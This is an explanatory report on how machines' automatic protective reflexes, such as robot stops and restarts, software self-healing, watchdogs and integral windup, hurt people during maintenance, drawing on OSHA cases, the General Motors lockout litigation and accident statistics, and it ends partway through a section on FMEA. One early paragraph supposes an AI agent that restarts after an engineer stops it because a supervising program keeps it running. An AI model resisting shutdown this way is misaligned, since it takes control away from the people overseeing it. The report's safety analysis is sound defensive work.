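# Unintended harm from defensive reflexes during maintenance of autonomous systems

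## What a defensive reflex is and why maintenance turns it into a hazard

A defensive reflex is a protective response that an autonomous system makes to a set trigger without waiting for a person. A robot arm stops when it hits something, a driverless car pulls over when a sensor fails, and a self-repairing cluster of servers restarts a program that has crashed. AI agents (programs built on an AI model that take actions through tools) have defensive reflexes too. Engineers design these reflexes for normal operation. When someone is servicing the system, updating it or running it with parts missing, the same reflexes can injure people or do damage.

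*Case Study 2*, a lesson on lockout/tagout from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), illustrates part of this problem. Lockout/tagout means isolating every energy source of a machine, locking it off and labelling it before work begins. At a car-parts plant where robots grease suspension parts inside fenced cages, an employee entered a cage to free a jammed robot arm and, as was usual there, locked nothing out. While freeing the arm, the employee tripped an electric eye, a sensor that reacts when something breaks a beam of light. The robot arm cycled, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease.

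The employer argued that lockout was unnecessary because the cage gate had an interlock, a device that stops motion while a guard is open. It said that someone had to close the gate and press several buttons to restart the machinery, and that a person inside would notice both the gate and the colleague at the control panel. It added that cutting the power wiped the robot's memory and that reprogramming it was slow.

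OSHA rejected all of these arguments. Freeing a jam is servicing, because the robot is not doing its production job. The gate halts the machine through the control circuit but leaves the power connected, and under the lockout rule, control circuitry does not count as a way of isolating energy. The employer could have dealt with the memory problem by rewiring the robot or reloading its program from another computer.

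The plant belonged to General Motors, and the dispute went to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears challenges to OSHA citations. The Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995) describes a worker who was releasing a jammed ball joint when her movement "apparently" triggered the grease unit. A union safety representative investigated and concluded that she had opened the gate as required. General Motors' engineer testified that she could not have, because opening the gate shut the machine down and restarting it took twelve steps. The operators who performed those steps stood three or four feet from anyone inside. The judge who first heard the evidence wrote in a 1993 decision, which the Commission affirmed in 1995, that the record made it impossible to tell which version was true.

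General Motors won anyway, because the rule covers only servicing where "unexpected" start-up could cause injury, and the commission reasoned that neither version met that test. If the worker had used the gate, the twelve steps would have warned her, and if she had got in some other way, she would have known that the machine could move at any moment. The chairman dissented, pointing out that a person could climb between the gate's horizontal rails and that nothing in the record suggested that the worker or General Motors had expected the machine to move. In *Reich v. General Motors Corporation* (1996), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the commission, holding that the rule does not apply to a machine that gives workers enough notice of start-up to get clear. OSHA's training page reports that outcome but still presents the agency's own view. Safety+Health's *Trump administration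 issues latest regulatory agenda* reported in July 2026 that OSHA planned to propose a modernised rule by November that would probably cover computer-based controls.

The court's reasoning holds when a colleague starts the machine from a control panel, because that takes time and the person inside can see or hear it. It helps much less when the worker's own arm triggers the start. If the worker never opened the gate, the machine was live, and a signal could make it move without anyone first pressing a sequence of buttons. The grease cycle was strictly a production response, and the defensive reflex in this case was the gate interlock, which everyone was relying on. But both are built the same way, and that construction makes them dangerous to a person working inside.

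### Trigger, decision rule and response

A defensive reflex has three parts. The trigger is a signal from a sensor or a monitoring program. The decision rule determines whether the signal is strong enough, or has lasted long enough, to require a response. The response is the action the system then takes.

*Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a reflex for robot arms as a pre-defined reaction to an unforeseen collision that changes the robot's control input for a limited time to prevent injury and damage. The decision rule is often just a threshold. For example, Franka Robotics, which makes robot arms, provides a command for setting the thresholds for detecting contact and collision. When a force exceeds the collision threshold, the arm reacts, in industrial practice nearly always by stopping.

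A legged robot responds to a loss of balance by moving its legs rapidly. Boston Dynamics' support page *Safe Handling for Spot* tells users to switch off the four-legged robot before lifting it, because its balance control keeps working while it is powered and may make its legs flail. A driverless car that loses a sensor it needs will slow down and pull over or stop to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, replaces a failed container (a packaged program) and moves work off servers that become unavailable. An AI agent in charge of software updates might have a rule to restore the previous version whenever a service fails three health checks in a row.

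Calling these behaviors reflexes does not imply intention. Spot's legs move because a controller is correcting a measured tilt, and Kubernetes restarts a program because too few copies are running. The same is true of an AI agent that comes back after an engineer stops it, if it does so because a supervising program is set to keep it running.

Most such reflexes run on a feedback loop that repeatedly senses the current condition, compares it with the desired one, and acts to reduce the difference. For example, if an operator has told Kubernetes to keep three copies of a program running and it counts only two, it starts another. It does this whether the third copy crashed or a technician shut it down on purpose, because the count is the same in both cases. Unless someone supplies the reason for the shutdown as a separate input, the loop treats maintenance as a fault to correct.

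The loop can also be very fast. In the robot system that Vorndamme and colleagues describe, the planner that chooses the arm's task works on a scale of roughly once a second, while the reflex runs in a control loop that repeats about a thousand times a second. On detecting a collision the reflex takes over from the planner, and it hands control back when the critical situation is over. Their example of a stop reflex shows what "stopping" means physically. Leaving out the terms that compensate for gravity and for the arm's rotation, the controller commands a force

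F = K(x₀ − x) − Dv

where x₀ is the arm's position at the moment of contact, x its position now, v its velocity, and K and D are constants for stiffness and damping. The first term behaves like a spring that pulls the arm back to the point where the contact happened; the second resists movement. An arm that has "stopped" in this way is still under power, and it pushes back against anyone who tries to move it.

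A system's safe state is the condition its designers want it to reach when something goes wrong. Engineers use the term "functional safety" for systems that, in the words of the compliance firm 3E, "detect dangerous conditions and automatically place equipment into a safe state". For a fixed robot arm, the safe state is usually standing still without power. A car at speed cannot simply cut its power, and a legged robot that does so falls over. For a server cluster, the safe state is continued service. Designers choose these states with particular dangers in mind, mostly those of operation, so a state that is safe for a passer-by or a customer may not be safe for a technician whose hand is in the mechanism.

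### What servicing changes

Maintenance workers have to enter spaces that the design assumed would be empty of people. Fences and gates keep production workers out of an industrial robot's reach, but OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors, notes that programmers and maintenance workers sometimes have to be inside while the power is on. One robot's reach may overlap with a neighbour's, so a robot other than the one under repair can hit a worker. Michigan State University investigators describe such a death. A worker apparently stepped over a lowered safety door and stood in one robot cell while working on the robot in the next. A robot from a third cell came into the space carrying a part, struck her head and crushed it against a fixture. Nobody had locked out the robots in the neighbouring cells.

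Servicing also changes what the sensors report. A technician may cover a camera with a cloth, unplug a force sensor or remove the panel that a proximity switch detects. The controller keeps reading these inputs and, depending on its design, may treat an altered or missing signal as a fault, an obstacle or an all-clear. Similar errors can occur when modules, the separate parts of a system, restart at different times. A controller that starts before its sensors are ready will base its first decisions on missing or default values, and a backup that starts before the main unit may detect no main unit and take over its work.

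OSHA notes that changes in the process, or the breakdown of a conveyor, clamp or process sensor, can cause unexpected reactions "even if everything is working as designed and validated". A robot program can also call up a second program with a different speed or position, and a worker who has been watching the first may not know the second exists.

### Four ways harm arises

The four headings below sort the accidents by what the reflex did. They are a convenience and do not come from a safety standard or the robotics literature. A single accident can belong under more than one heading.

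A reflex can fire on false input, a signal that does not match the actual condition. For example, when a technician unplugs a network cable, monitoring software can mark a healthy server as failed, and a second server starts doing the same work. With machinery, much depends on whether a false signal starts the machine or stops it. In the General Motors litigation, OSHA's inspectors testified that a short circuit could set two of the machines moving. The company's engineer replied that the inspectors had assumed a two-wire, 110-volt system, but General Motors used a three-wire, 220-volt system, in which a short circuit would shut the machine down. The judge believed him. Designers cannot prevent every false signal, but they can often make the most likely ones stop the machine.

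A reflex can fire correctly and still do harm, because its response suits operation and not servicing. Stopping is a good reaction when an arm bumps a person who is free to step back, but Vorndamme and colleagues explain that it can keep a hand clamped between the arm and a table. Pulling the arm back avoids the clamping but may swing the arm into someone behind it. For the clamped case, they recommend a reflex that only cancels the arm's weight, so that the person can push it away, though even this does not rule out a second collision. A reflex can do little about the force of the first blow, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and effective mass, but it can change how long the squeezing lasts afterwards. By their account, the squeezing causes most real injuries, and deaths especially. Spot's flailing legs are another example of a correct reflex that can do harm. The balance control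 measures a real disturbance and reacts as it would on a staircase, even though someone is holding the robot.

The opposite problem occurs when someone relies on a reflex that is off or that nothing has triggered. OSHA advises putting a robot in manual mode when people must work inside its space with the power on, but warns that some of the safeguards that work in automatic mode may be inactive in manual. Manual mode protects a technician from the production program, but it can also remove a protection the technician is counting on. At another General Motors plant in the same litigation, a toolmaker replacing bearings in a press had to put his hands inside the die. According to the judge's findings, which the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission affirmed, he neither locked out the press nor released its compressed air. He parked his 100-to-150-pound tool cart in front of the open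 gate so that it could not close. Nobody was hurt, and the judge accepted that a restart would have taken eight steps, but the toolmaker was relying on a cart and an interlock to protect his hands. If General Motors was right that the woman in the grease accident had not opened the gate, she was working next to an interlock that nothing had triggered.

Lastly, a system can resume by itself when the condition that stopped it clears. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the sensor's normal signal, so the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA lists as a possible cause the lack of any safeguard that would both stop the robot and keep it from restarting.

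Self-resumption is often a deliberate feature. A reflex lasts only "a limited duration", and a robot that needed a person to tell it to continue after every light bump would be of little use on a production line. Vorndamme and colleagues make an exception for braking, which they class as a reaction that abandons the task because the robot continues only after a user tells it to. That is better for maintenance, but it leaves the decision to whoever is at the controls, and that person may not know that anyone is inside. In another of OSHA's examples, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the robot struck the maintenance worker's hand.

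## What accident records show about maintenance injuries

OSHA's examples show how a robot can injure someone servicing it, but there are too few of them to show how common such accidents are. OSHA also cites older studies from Sweden and Japan, in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and repair. In newer counts from the United States, South Korea and Germany, a large share of the victims were also servicing the machine or clearing a fault when it hurt them. None of these counts has a field for whether a defensive reflex made the machine move. They also leave out the hours people spent on maintenance, so they cannot show the risk per hour of maintenance.

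### Deaths in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths over those 26 years. Larry Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, used a national census of fatal work injuries that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government investigations. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written account of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read the matches to confirm that a robot had played a part.

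Layne read the 41 accounts a second time for what was happening at the time, and found planned or emergency maintenance in 24 of them (58.5%). Seventeen of the 24 described the type of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Unjamming and sensor cleaning can both set off an automatic restart, as in OSHA's reflector case.

In 32 of the 41 deaths (78%), the account described direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Layne does not say how many of these 32 deaths happened during maintenance, but because 24 of the 41 did, at least 15 must have involved both.

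Layne treats the 58.5% as a lower bound, because a death may have happened during maintenance even if the account doesn't mention it. Only 11 deaths carry the census's event code for getting caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning, which does not cover workers who fell or whom the robot struck. Relying on that code alone would miss at least 13 of the 24 maintenance deaths that Layne found by reading the accounts.

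Maintenance came up in 8 of 19 accounts (42.1%) from 1992 to 2004 and in 16 of 22 (72.7%) from 2005 to 2017. With so few accounts, a gap at least this wide would turn up by chance about 6% of the time even if the true share had been the same in both periods (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

The accounts also became fuller. From 2011 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, gave its coders much more space to describe each death. The number of accounts that included the type of robot rose from 10 of 19 to 20 of 22. The number that mentioned maintenance also doubled, from 8 to 16, as one would expect if the later accounts were simply more complete. This doesn't prove that fuller accounts caused the increase, because the accounts that include a robot type need not be the ones that mention maintenance. Still, both explanations Layne suggests for the increase involve better information,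 and neither requires maintenance to have become more dangerous.

The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot probably fell, although worldwide installations are only a rough measure of the number of robots in American factories. Layne thinks the search missed some deaths because it left out words such as "manipulator" and "effector".

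### Severe injuries and minor ones

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers mostly nonfatal injuries. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, using the reports that US employers must send OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet.

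Sanders and colleagues searched the accounts for patterns in the task, the mechanism and the contributing factors. They concluded that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities, and that strategies for after contact should focus on limiting finger amputations. The second recommendation directly concerns reflexes, because an arm that stops on contact can keep a hand clamped. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* lists pinching and pinning among the most frequent mechanisms in OSHA injury data on stationary robots.

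Deaths and amputations are the most severe robot injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers all robot injuries for which workers claimed compensation, and 85% of its cases involved no more than seven days off work. A keyword search found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not", leaving 1,076, the largest set of robot injury claims so far.

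Reviewers then tried to work out whether the robot had power at the time. It did in 522 claims and did not in 202, while the other 352 descriptions were too vague to tell. The robot was therefore off in 28% of the claims where reviewers could decide. Some common injuries do not require a powered robot. About a fifth of all claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and another tenth from falls, slips and trips. A powered reflex cannot have caused an injury from a robot that was off, so reflexes may matter less among everyday injuries than among deaths, where the robot was usually moving.

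Suresh and colleagues give no figure for maintenance, but they list claims by occupation. Industrial machinery mechanics made 56 claims (5.2%), compared with 123 by welders and related trades. These counts only hint at how many injuries happened during maintenance, because a welder may also free a stuck part, and job titles don't reliably show what someone was doing.

Mobile robots account for 6% of the Ohio claims, 17% of the deaths Layne studied and 30% of the severe accidents. The severe accidents are the most recent, so the high figure could reflect the spread of mobile robots. It could also reflect differences in severity and in which employers each system covers. None of the three studies reports separate figures for legged or humanoid robots, and the newest data are from 2022.

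### What counts as maintenance

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. It classifies 43% of them as occurring during maintenance, 46% during operation and 11% during installation or preparation.

However, Lee and colleagues describe the operation accidents as involving "abnormal jobs" and give three typical ones: removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products are in good order, and dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moves. Under OSHA's definition, the first would usually be servicing, as freeing the jammed arm was in the General Motors case. They do not say how many accidents happened during each job. The maintenance share could be anywhere from 43% to 89%, depending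 on how many of the operation accidents one reclassifies as maintenance.

The same difficulty is clearer in German figures. Matthias Umbreit, a safety specialist at BGHM, the accident insurer for Germany's wood and metal trades, analysed 51 serious accidents at robot installations from 2009 to 2016. According to his slides on that work (Umbreit, 2017), only 10% happened during maintenance and cleaning, another 10% during trial runs and assembly, 4% during set-up and similar work, and 76% during production faults.

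Much of the difference between Umbreit's 10% and Layne's 58.5% probably comes from how they define their categories. When a worker goes in to free a stuck part, Layne counts this as maintenance, while Umbreit counts it as a production fault. Umbreit's maintenance and production-fault categories together total 86%.

Even the German category has changed. Umbreit (2019), in *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, has a nearly identical chart for 52 accidents, but the largest slice, now 77%, is labelled "production/fault", which could also include ordinary production. Umbreit (2021), in *Industrierobotik*, states more definitely that more than three quarters of all accidents at industrial robot installations happen while someone is clearing a fault, based on national insurance data for 2010–2018.

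If that is right, much of the danger is to whoever tries to get a stalled machine running again, who may be an operator. A factory that trains only its technicians in lockout would miss many of the people most likely to need that training.

INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, quotes a European estimate that maintenance accounts for 15–20% of all work accidents and 10–15% of fatal ones. Layne's and Lee's shares for robots are much higher. One likely reason is that fences prevent many accidents in normal operation, which raises maintenance's share of the remaining accidents even if maintenance is no more dangerous.

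### From shares to rates

To measure how dangerous maintenance is, one needs to know how many hours people spend on it. None of these datasets includes those hours, so this section has to use an invented example.

Suppose that workers at a group of factories spend a million hours a year on robot lines, 5% of it on maintenance. They have 100 accidents, 58 of them during maintenance. The rates are then:

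maintenance: 58 accidents / 50,000 hours = 1.16 per 1,000 hours

other work: 42 accidents / 950,000 hours = 0.044 per 1,000 hours

An hour of maintenance is about 26 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. In general, if s is the share of accidents that happen in maintenance and h is the share of hours, the relative risk is

RR = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

The 58% is close to Layne's figure, but the 5% is made up, and the result depends heavily on it:

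| Share of hours spent on maintenance | Relative risk if 58% of accidents happen in maintenance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26 |
| 20% | 5.5 |
| 58% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 |

Maintenance could account for 90% of exposure, as in the last row, if exposure means only time within the robot's reach, because the fence keeps nearly everyone else out. If exposure means all the time that people work on a robot line, maintenance is probably a small part of it. The same factory could have a relative risk of 0.15 on the first definition and 26 on the second. The second figure would suit an insurer comparing jobs, but the first is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the procedures for working inside the fence are effective.

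There is some evidence that maintenance workers face a higher risk. INRS found that maintenance staff in France have more frequent and more serious accidents than expected for their numbers. The finding compares accidents with headcount and covers all kinds of maintenance, so it is evidence that the risk is higher, but not of how much higher it is for people who maintain robots.

Germany does have accident rates per robot. DGUV's *Industrieroboter* (2015), a guide from the umbrella body of the country's statutory accident insurers, charts accidents that kept someone off work for more than three days. Uni Kassel's *Robotik und KI* uses that chart to give an average of 276 ordinary and 7 serious accidents a year for 2005–2012. The number of installed robots grew from 126,000 to 161,988 in that period, so there were roughly two accidents a year for every 1,000 robots. The true rate was lower,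 because the accident count also includes automatic machines and transfer lines that are not robots.

A later estimate is much lower. In Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, the company's technology officer, David Brandt, divides accident counts he received from Umbreit by the estimated number of robots in use. The result is 0.43 accidents per 1,000 robots in 2020, after an average fall of 6–7% a year since 2013. Universal Robots sells robots and has an interest in the result, though the accident counts come from the insurers. The two German estimates may not cover the same machines, so the gap between them doesn't show how much safety has improved.

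Brandt also compares robots with forklifts. Citing an OSHA estimate that each forklift has roughly an 8% chance of an accident per year, he calculates that the risk is 186 times that of a robot. But a forklift normally has a driver aboard whenever it moves, while a fenced robot can run for a whole shift with nobody in reach, so the difference would probably be much smaller per hour of human contact.

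Ohio's figures have a similar limitation. Robot-related claims there fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. But they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for many employers, so they cannot tell how much of the fall came from safer robots and how much from changes in the number of people working near them.

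### Whether a reflex caused the movement

Even perfect exposure data would not show how many of these accidents involved a defensive reflex. Layne attributes 32 deaths to robots "moving under their own power", a single category that could include an arm continuing its production program, one that a colleague had started from the control panel, and one that resumed by itself when a sensor cleared. Investigators have documented deaths that followed a tripped light sensor or the removal of debris from a stalled vehicle, so automatic restarts do kill people, but these totals don't show how often.

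The Korean categories are more detailed but still do not settle the question. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. Within unsafe behaviour, 13 cases were "random operation by others", which presumably means that a colleague set the robot moving. The largest group by far was "access to dangerous places or parts", with 148 cases. This category records where the victim was but not why the robot moved. It would include both a worker who walked into a moving arm and one who cleaned a sensor on a stationary robot and was still within reach when it resumed moving.

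Lee and colleagues conclude that companies should give more weight to operators' psychology and personal traits when assessing risks. Haste and fatigue surely play a part, but the study's coding scheme assigns each accident to either a behaviour or a condition, and the accidents in this report often involve both. If a robot restarts while someone is leaning into it, a coder who picks "access to dangerous places" records what the worker did but not that the machine restarted.

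The German statistics have the same weakness. The largest cause in Umbreit's 2021 slides is "loss of control" of a machine, at 34%. That heading could cover an automatic restart, a broken part or a steering mistake.

In one of the Ohio claims, an employee was working on an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart that moves goods around a site. He reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. The reviewers coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered. Those labels are correct, but they do not explain why the wheel moved. The vehicle may have been resuming its route after an obstacle cleared, responding to the switch, or malfunctioning, and each would call for a different remedy.

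Accidents in which someone relied on a reflex that was switched off are probably even harder to find. When manual mode has disabled a safeguard, the report may include only the fact that the arm struck a technician. The movement would not prompt anyone to check which protections had been active.

NIOSH has complained about the records for years. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2019), it said that the lack of standard codes for robot injuries "makes it hard to identify the frequency of incidents". At the time, investigators in Washington State were searching for cases by keyword in the state's injury data and through reports from field inspectors, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was later considering a separate code for robots (Layne, 2023). This code would make the accidents easier to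 count but would not show what made the robot move.

Accident records need more detail before investigators can use them to identify a defensive reflex. The Ohio reviewers had one to three sentences per claim. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structure and detail in OSHA's severe injury reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. Investigators would also need to know which operating mode the robot was in, what signal or command came just before it moved, and whether it could restart without anyone pressing a reset button.

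## Listing a machine's automatic responses before work begins

Before a job starts, a maintenance team can list every automatic response that could act while someone is within reach of the machine. The list usually shows which signals could make the machine move and whether it could restart without a reset. It has to be wide enough to include responses that a bystander could trigger, as one death among OSHA's robot cases shows. A worker's foot tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform came down and killed him. *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that he had been watching a maintenance technician at work.

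### Building the list

The list has to cover more than the robot arm. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety* defines the robot system to include any devices and sensors the robot needs for its task, along with the communication links that sequence or monitor it. The list also has to include any neighbouring robot whose reach overlaps the work area and any software that can send orders from elsewhere. In *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, Berger, Buysse and colleagues (2025) analysed mobile robots in a factory and found that the fleet-control software, which chooses their routes, could add significantly to the safety provided by each robot's design. That software can also send a robot down an aisle where someone is working.

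Within that boundary, it helps to work backwards from whatever can move, squeeze, drop or release pressure. For each motor, valve and brake, the team traces every signal that can switch it back through the control program to a sensor, a timer or another computer. Searching only for functions labelled "safety" would miss responses like the grease cycle at General Motors, which was part of production.

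Automatic responses can also be hidden in the robot's own program. Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, describe a robot that picks parts for assembly kits. Its behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions, begins by checking whether the right gripper is attached. If it is not, the robot goes and attaches it. This is sensible in production, but if a technician removed the gripper for servicing and left the program running, the check could send the arm to fetch a gripper.

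Maintenance logs show which jobs need the list most. *Unexpected motion hazard exposures on a large robotic assembly system* (NIOSH, 1989) reviewed five months of logged maintenance on an assembly line and noted, for each job, whether the robot's drives had power available and whether the work required entering the robot's reach. Jobs that meet both conditions deserve attention first. NIOSH also advised the manufacturer to let maintenance staff log safety concerns, which could reveal automatic movements that never reached an accident report because they hurt nobody.

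For each response, the team records the trigger, the inputs the response relies on, what the machine does, what happens if an input is missing, what re-arms the response and who can suppress it. Manuals often leave out the effect of a missing input, and the surest way to find it is to get everyone outside the fence, unplug or cover each input in turn, and watch what the machine does.

The re-arming condition needs the same care, because it can differ between responses in a single cell. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) analyses a spot-welding cell in which the robot stops if it and the operator are both in the hand-over area, and resumes once the operator has left. The robot also stops if the operator gets close to the welding spot, but then it resumes only after the operator has left and acknowledged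 a notice on the control panel. A technician who knows only that the robot stops when someone comes near cannot tell whether it will resume as soon as they leave.

The last entry, which lists who can suppress the response, should also include what replaces it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires a dedicated operating mode for tasks in which someone has to suspend the installed safeguards. The mode must automatically select suitable alternative safeguards, unless the team uses another approved method.

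Once the list is complete, the team goes through the job step by step and marks every response whose inputs the work will change. The team repeats this review whenever it adds a safeguard. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) include troubleshooting and servicing in their risk assessment for construction robots. They repeat the assessment after each change because a measure against one danger can create or worsen another.

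### An example cell

In this invented example, a robot arm takes metal parts from a fixture and puts them on a conveyor. A fence surrounds the arm, with an interlocked gate for staff and a light curtain, a row of light beams, across the opening where parts leave. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* recommends a similar combination, with gates that stop the robot and light curtains or floor sensors as backup. The list entries for this cell are also invented, and a real cell could differ in every one. A protective stop is a stop that the machine's own safety system triggers.

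| Response | Trigger | Inputs it relies on | What the machine does | If an input is missing | What re-arms it | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate interlock | Gate opens | Two switch contacts on the gate | Protective stop | A cut wire reads as an open gate, so the robot stops | Closing the gate, then pressing reset outside the fence | Holder of the manual-mode key |
| Light curtain | Something blocks a beam | Beam receivers; a muting sensor that lets parts through | Protective stop | Dead receiver: robot stops. Muting sensor stuck on: curtain has no effect | Beams clear; no reset needed | Muting sensor, automatically; holder of the manual-mode key |
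| Part sensor | Part blocks the sensor's beam | One light sensor | Arm starts a pick | Unplugged sensor reads as "part present" | Next change in the signal | Operator who pauses the program |
| Gripper retry | Fingers close on nothing | Finger-position sensor | Gripper opens and the arm tries again, up to three times | Unplugged sensor reads as "no part", so the arm retries | Start of the next pick | Programmer |
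| Collision detection | Estimated contact force passes a threshold | Joint torque sensors; stored weight of gripper and part | Arm stops and holds its position under power | Wrong stored weight causes false stops or missed contacts | Acknowledgement on the hand-held controller | Anyone with the password for the thresholds |

Suppose a technician has to replace the part sensor. She opens the gate, which stops the robot, and unplugs the sensor. A part normally blocks the sensor's beam, so the controller interprets the lost signal as a part in the fixture. The controller cannot start a pick while the gate is open, but depending on the program, it may store the request. If it does, and a colleague closes the gate and presses reset while the technician is still inside, the arm will reach for the missing part.

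Every device in this sequence works as designed, but the combination is dangerous, so the team has to read the rows together for each step of the job. A sensor that sends a signal only when it detects a part would help, because the controller would then treat an unplugged sensor as an empty fixture. The light curtain also needs a reset, because someone who has stepped all the way through it no longer blocks any beams, and without a reset it would let the robot restart with that person inside.

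### How an offline module can make a machine move

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed a prototype with two robot arms that hold patients in position for breast X-rays. They found that many of its hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken components. They studied a clinical procedure, but maintenance probably makes all three problems more common because modules go offline and come back at different times. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control physical machines, lists similar operational hazards, including outdated state estimates and failed handoffs of control.

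When a sensor goes offline, the controller may keep its last reading or substitute a default, and either can look normal. A distance sensor stuck at three metres still shows a clear path after someone has stepped into it. A force sensor that defaults to zero reads as if the arm were touching nothing, so the arm can press on a person without the controller registering contact. To prevent this, designers can timestamp every reading and have the controller treat old ones as missing. Stefanakos and colleagues also call for plausibility checks. For example, a working force sensor's reading usually jitters slightly, so a perfectly constant one is suspicious.

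A watchdog is a timer that another module has to reset at regular intervals. If the reset does not arrive in time, the watchdog triggers a stop, a restart or a switch to a backup. This can surprise a technician who pauses a program to inspect it, because the pause also stops the resets. But a machine with no watchdog can carry on with an old command indefinitely. *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017) describes an analysis of automated guided vehicles at an aerospace manufacturer in which the lack of a timeout on the operator's commands was a possible cause of a collision. Even with a watchdog, a machine can keep moving until the timeout expires, so a vehicle moving at 1 m/s with a half-second timeout travels half a metre before the watchdog reacts.

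Watchdogs can also miss faults, since most check only that messages arrive. In another of Peper's scenarios, a hardware fault freezes an input, so the controller keeps sending the old drive command after the operator has changed it. An ordinary watchdog would not react because the messages would still arrive on time.

Modules can also be in different modes at the same time. A technician might put a cell in manual and then restart the robot controller, which starts in automatic by default while the panel still shows manual. People can also be wrong about a machine's state. At Peper's manufacturer, a worker could switch off a vehicle's safety scanners to finish a job, and the next operator had no indication that they were off. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021) studied mode awareness in a more complicated machine, an arm and gripper on a driverless base, whose operator has to keep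 track of several devices' modes. One safeguard is to allow movement only when every module reports the same mode, and to treat a missing report as a mismatch.

Some messaging software stores undelivered messages and sends them when the receiver reconnects. This is useful for parts orders, but a robot arm could carry out a stored movement command ten minutes late, with a technician beside it. Movement commands therefore need an expiry time. It is safer still to discard the queue at both the sending and receiving ends after a disconnection and wait for someone to give a new start command.

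### Integral windup

A controller can build up a dangerous command by itself, without any stored message. Many position controllers have an integral term, which adds up the position error over time and turns the total into torque:

τ = Kᵢ ∫ e dt

Here e is the difference between the joint's target angle and its actual angle, and Kᵢ is the integral gain. The integral term overcomes steady loads such as friction. If the joint stays slightly short of its target, the torque grows until the joint moves. If the motor is disconnected, the joint cannot move and the torque command keeps growing, which engineers call integral windup.

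Take a gain of 5 N·m per rad·s and a constant error of 0.1 rad, about six degrees, while the motor is disconnected for 60 seconds:

stored torque = 5 × 0.1 × 60 = 30 N·m

If the joint has an inertia of 1 kg·m², then on reconnection:

acceleration = 30 / 1 = 30 rad/s²

speed after 0.1 s = 30 × 0.1 = 3 rad/s

speed at a reach of 0.8 m = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 m/s

By then the joint has turned 0.15 rad and is past its target, but the stored torque has hardly changed. The integral term would need another 60 seconds of 0.1 rad error in the opposite direction to cancel it. The calculation leaves out gravity, friction and the controller's other terms. Friction and damping would slow a real arm. A proportional term, which responds to the current error, would push the arm the same way as the stored torque until the arm passed its target, then pull it back.

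Clamping limits the integral term. With a limit of 2 N·m, the stored torque stops growing after four seconds, and 0.1 seconds after reconnection the arm's end is moving at 0.16 m/s instead of 2.4 m/s. Resetting the term to zero at reconnection reduces that speed further, to about 2 mm/s in this example.

A reset works only if the controller registers the reconnection. If a technician pulls out a motor cable and the software still lists the motor as enabled, nothing triggers the reset, but a clamp still limits the torque. With either method, the arm may sag if it loses torque from the integral term that was helping to hold it up. Designers can avoid this by separately calculating the torque needed to counter gravity, so that the integral term has only small errors to correct.

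### Two methods for finding what the list misses

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a machine or the steps of a process one at a time. For each, the team asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect the failure would have and how anyone would detect it. Teams often score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

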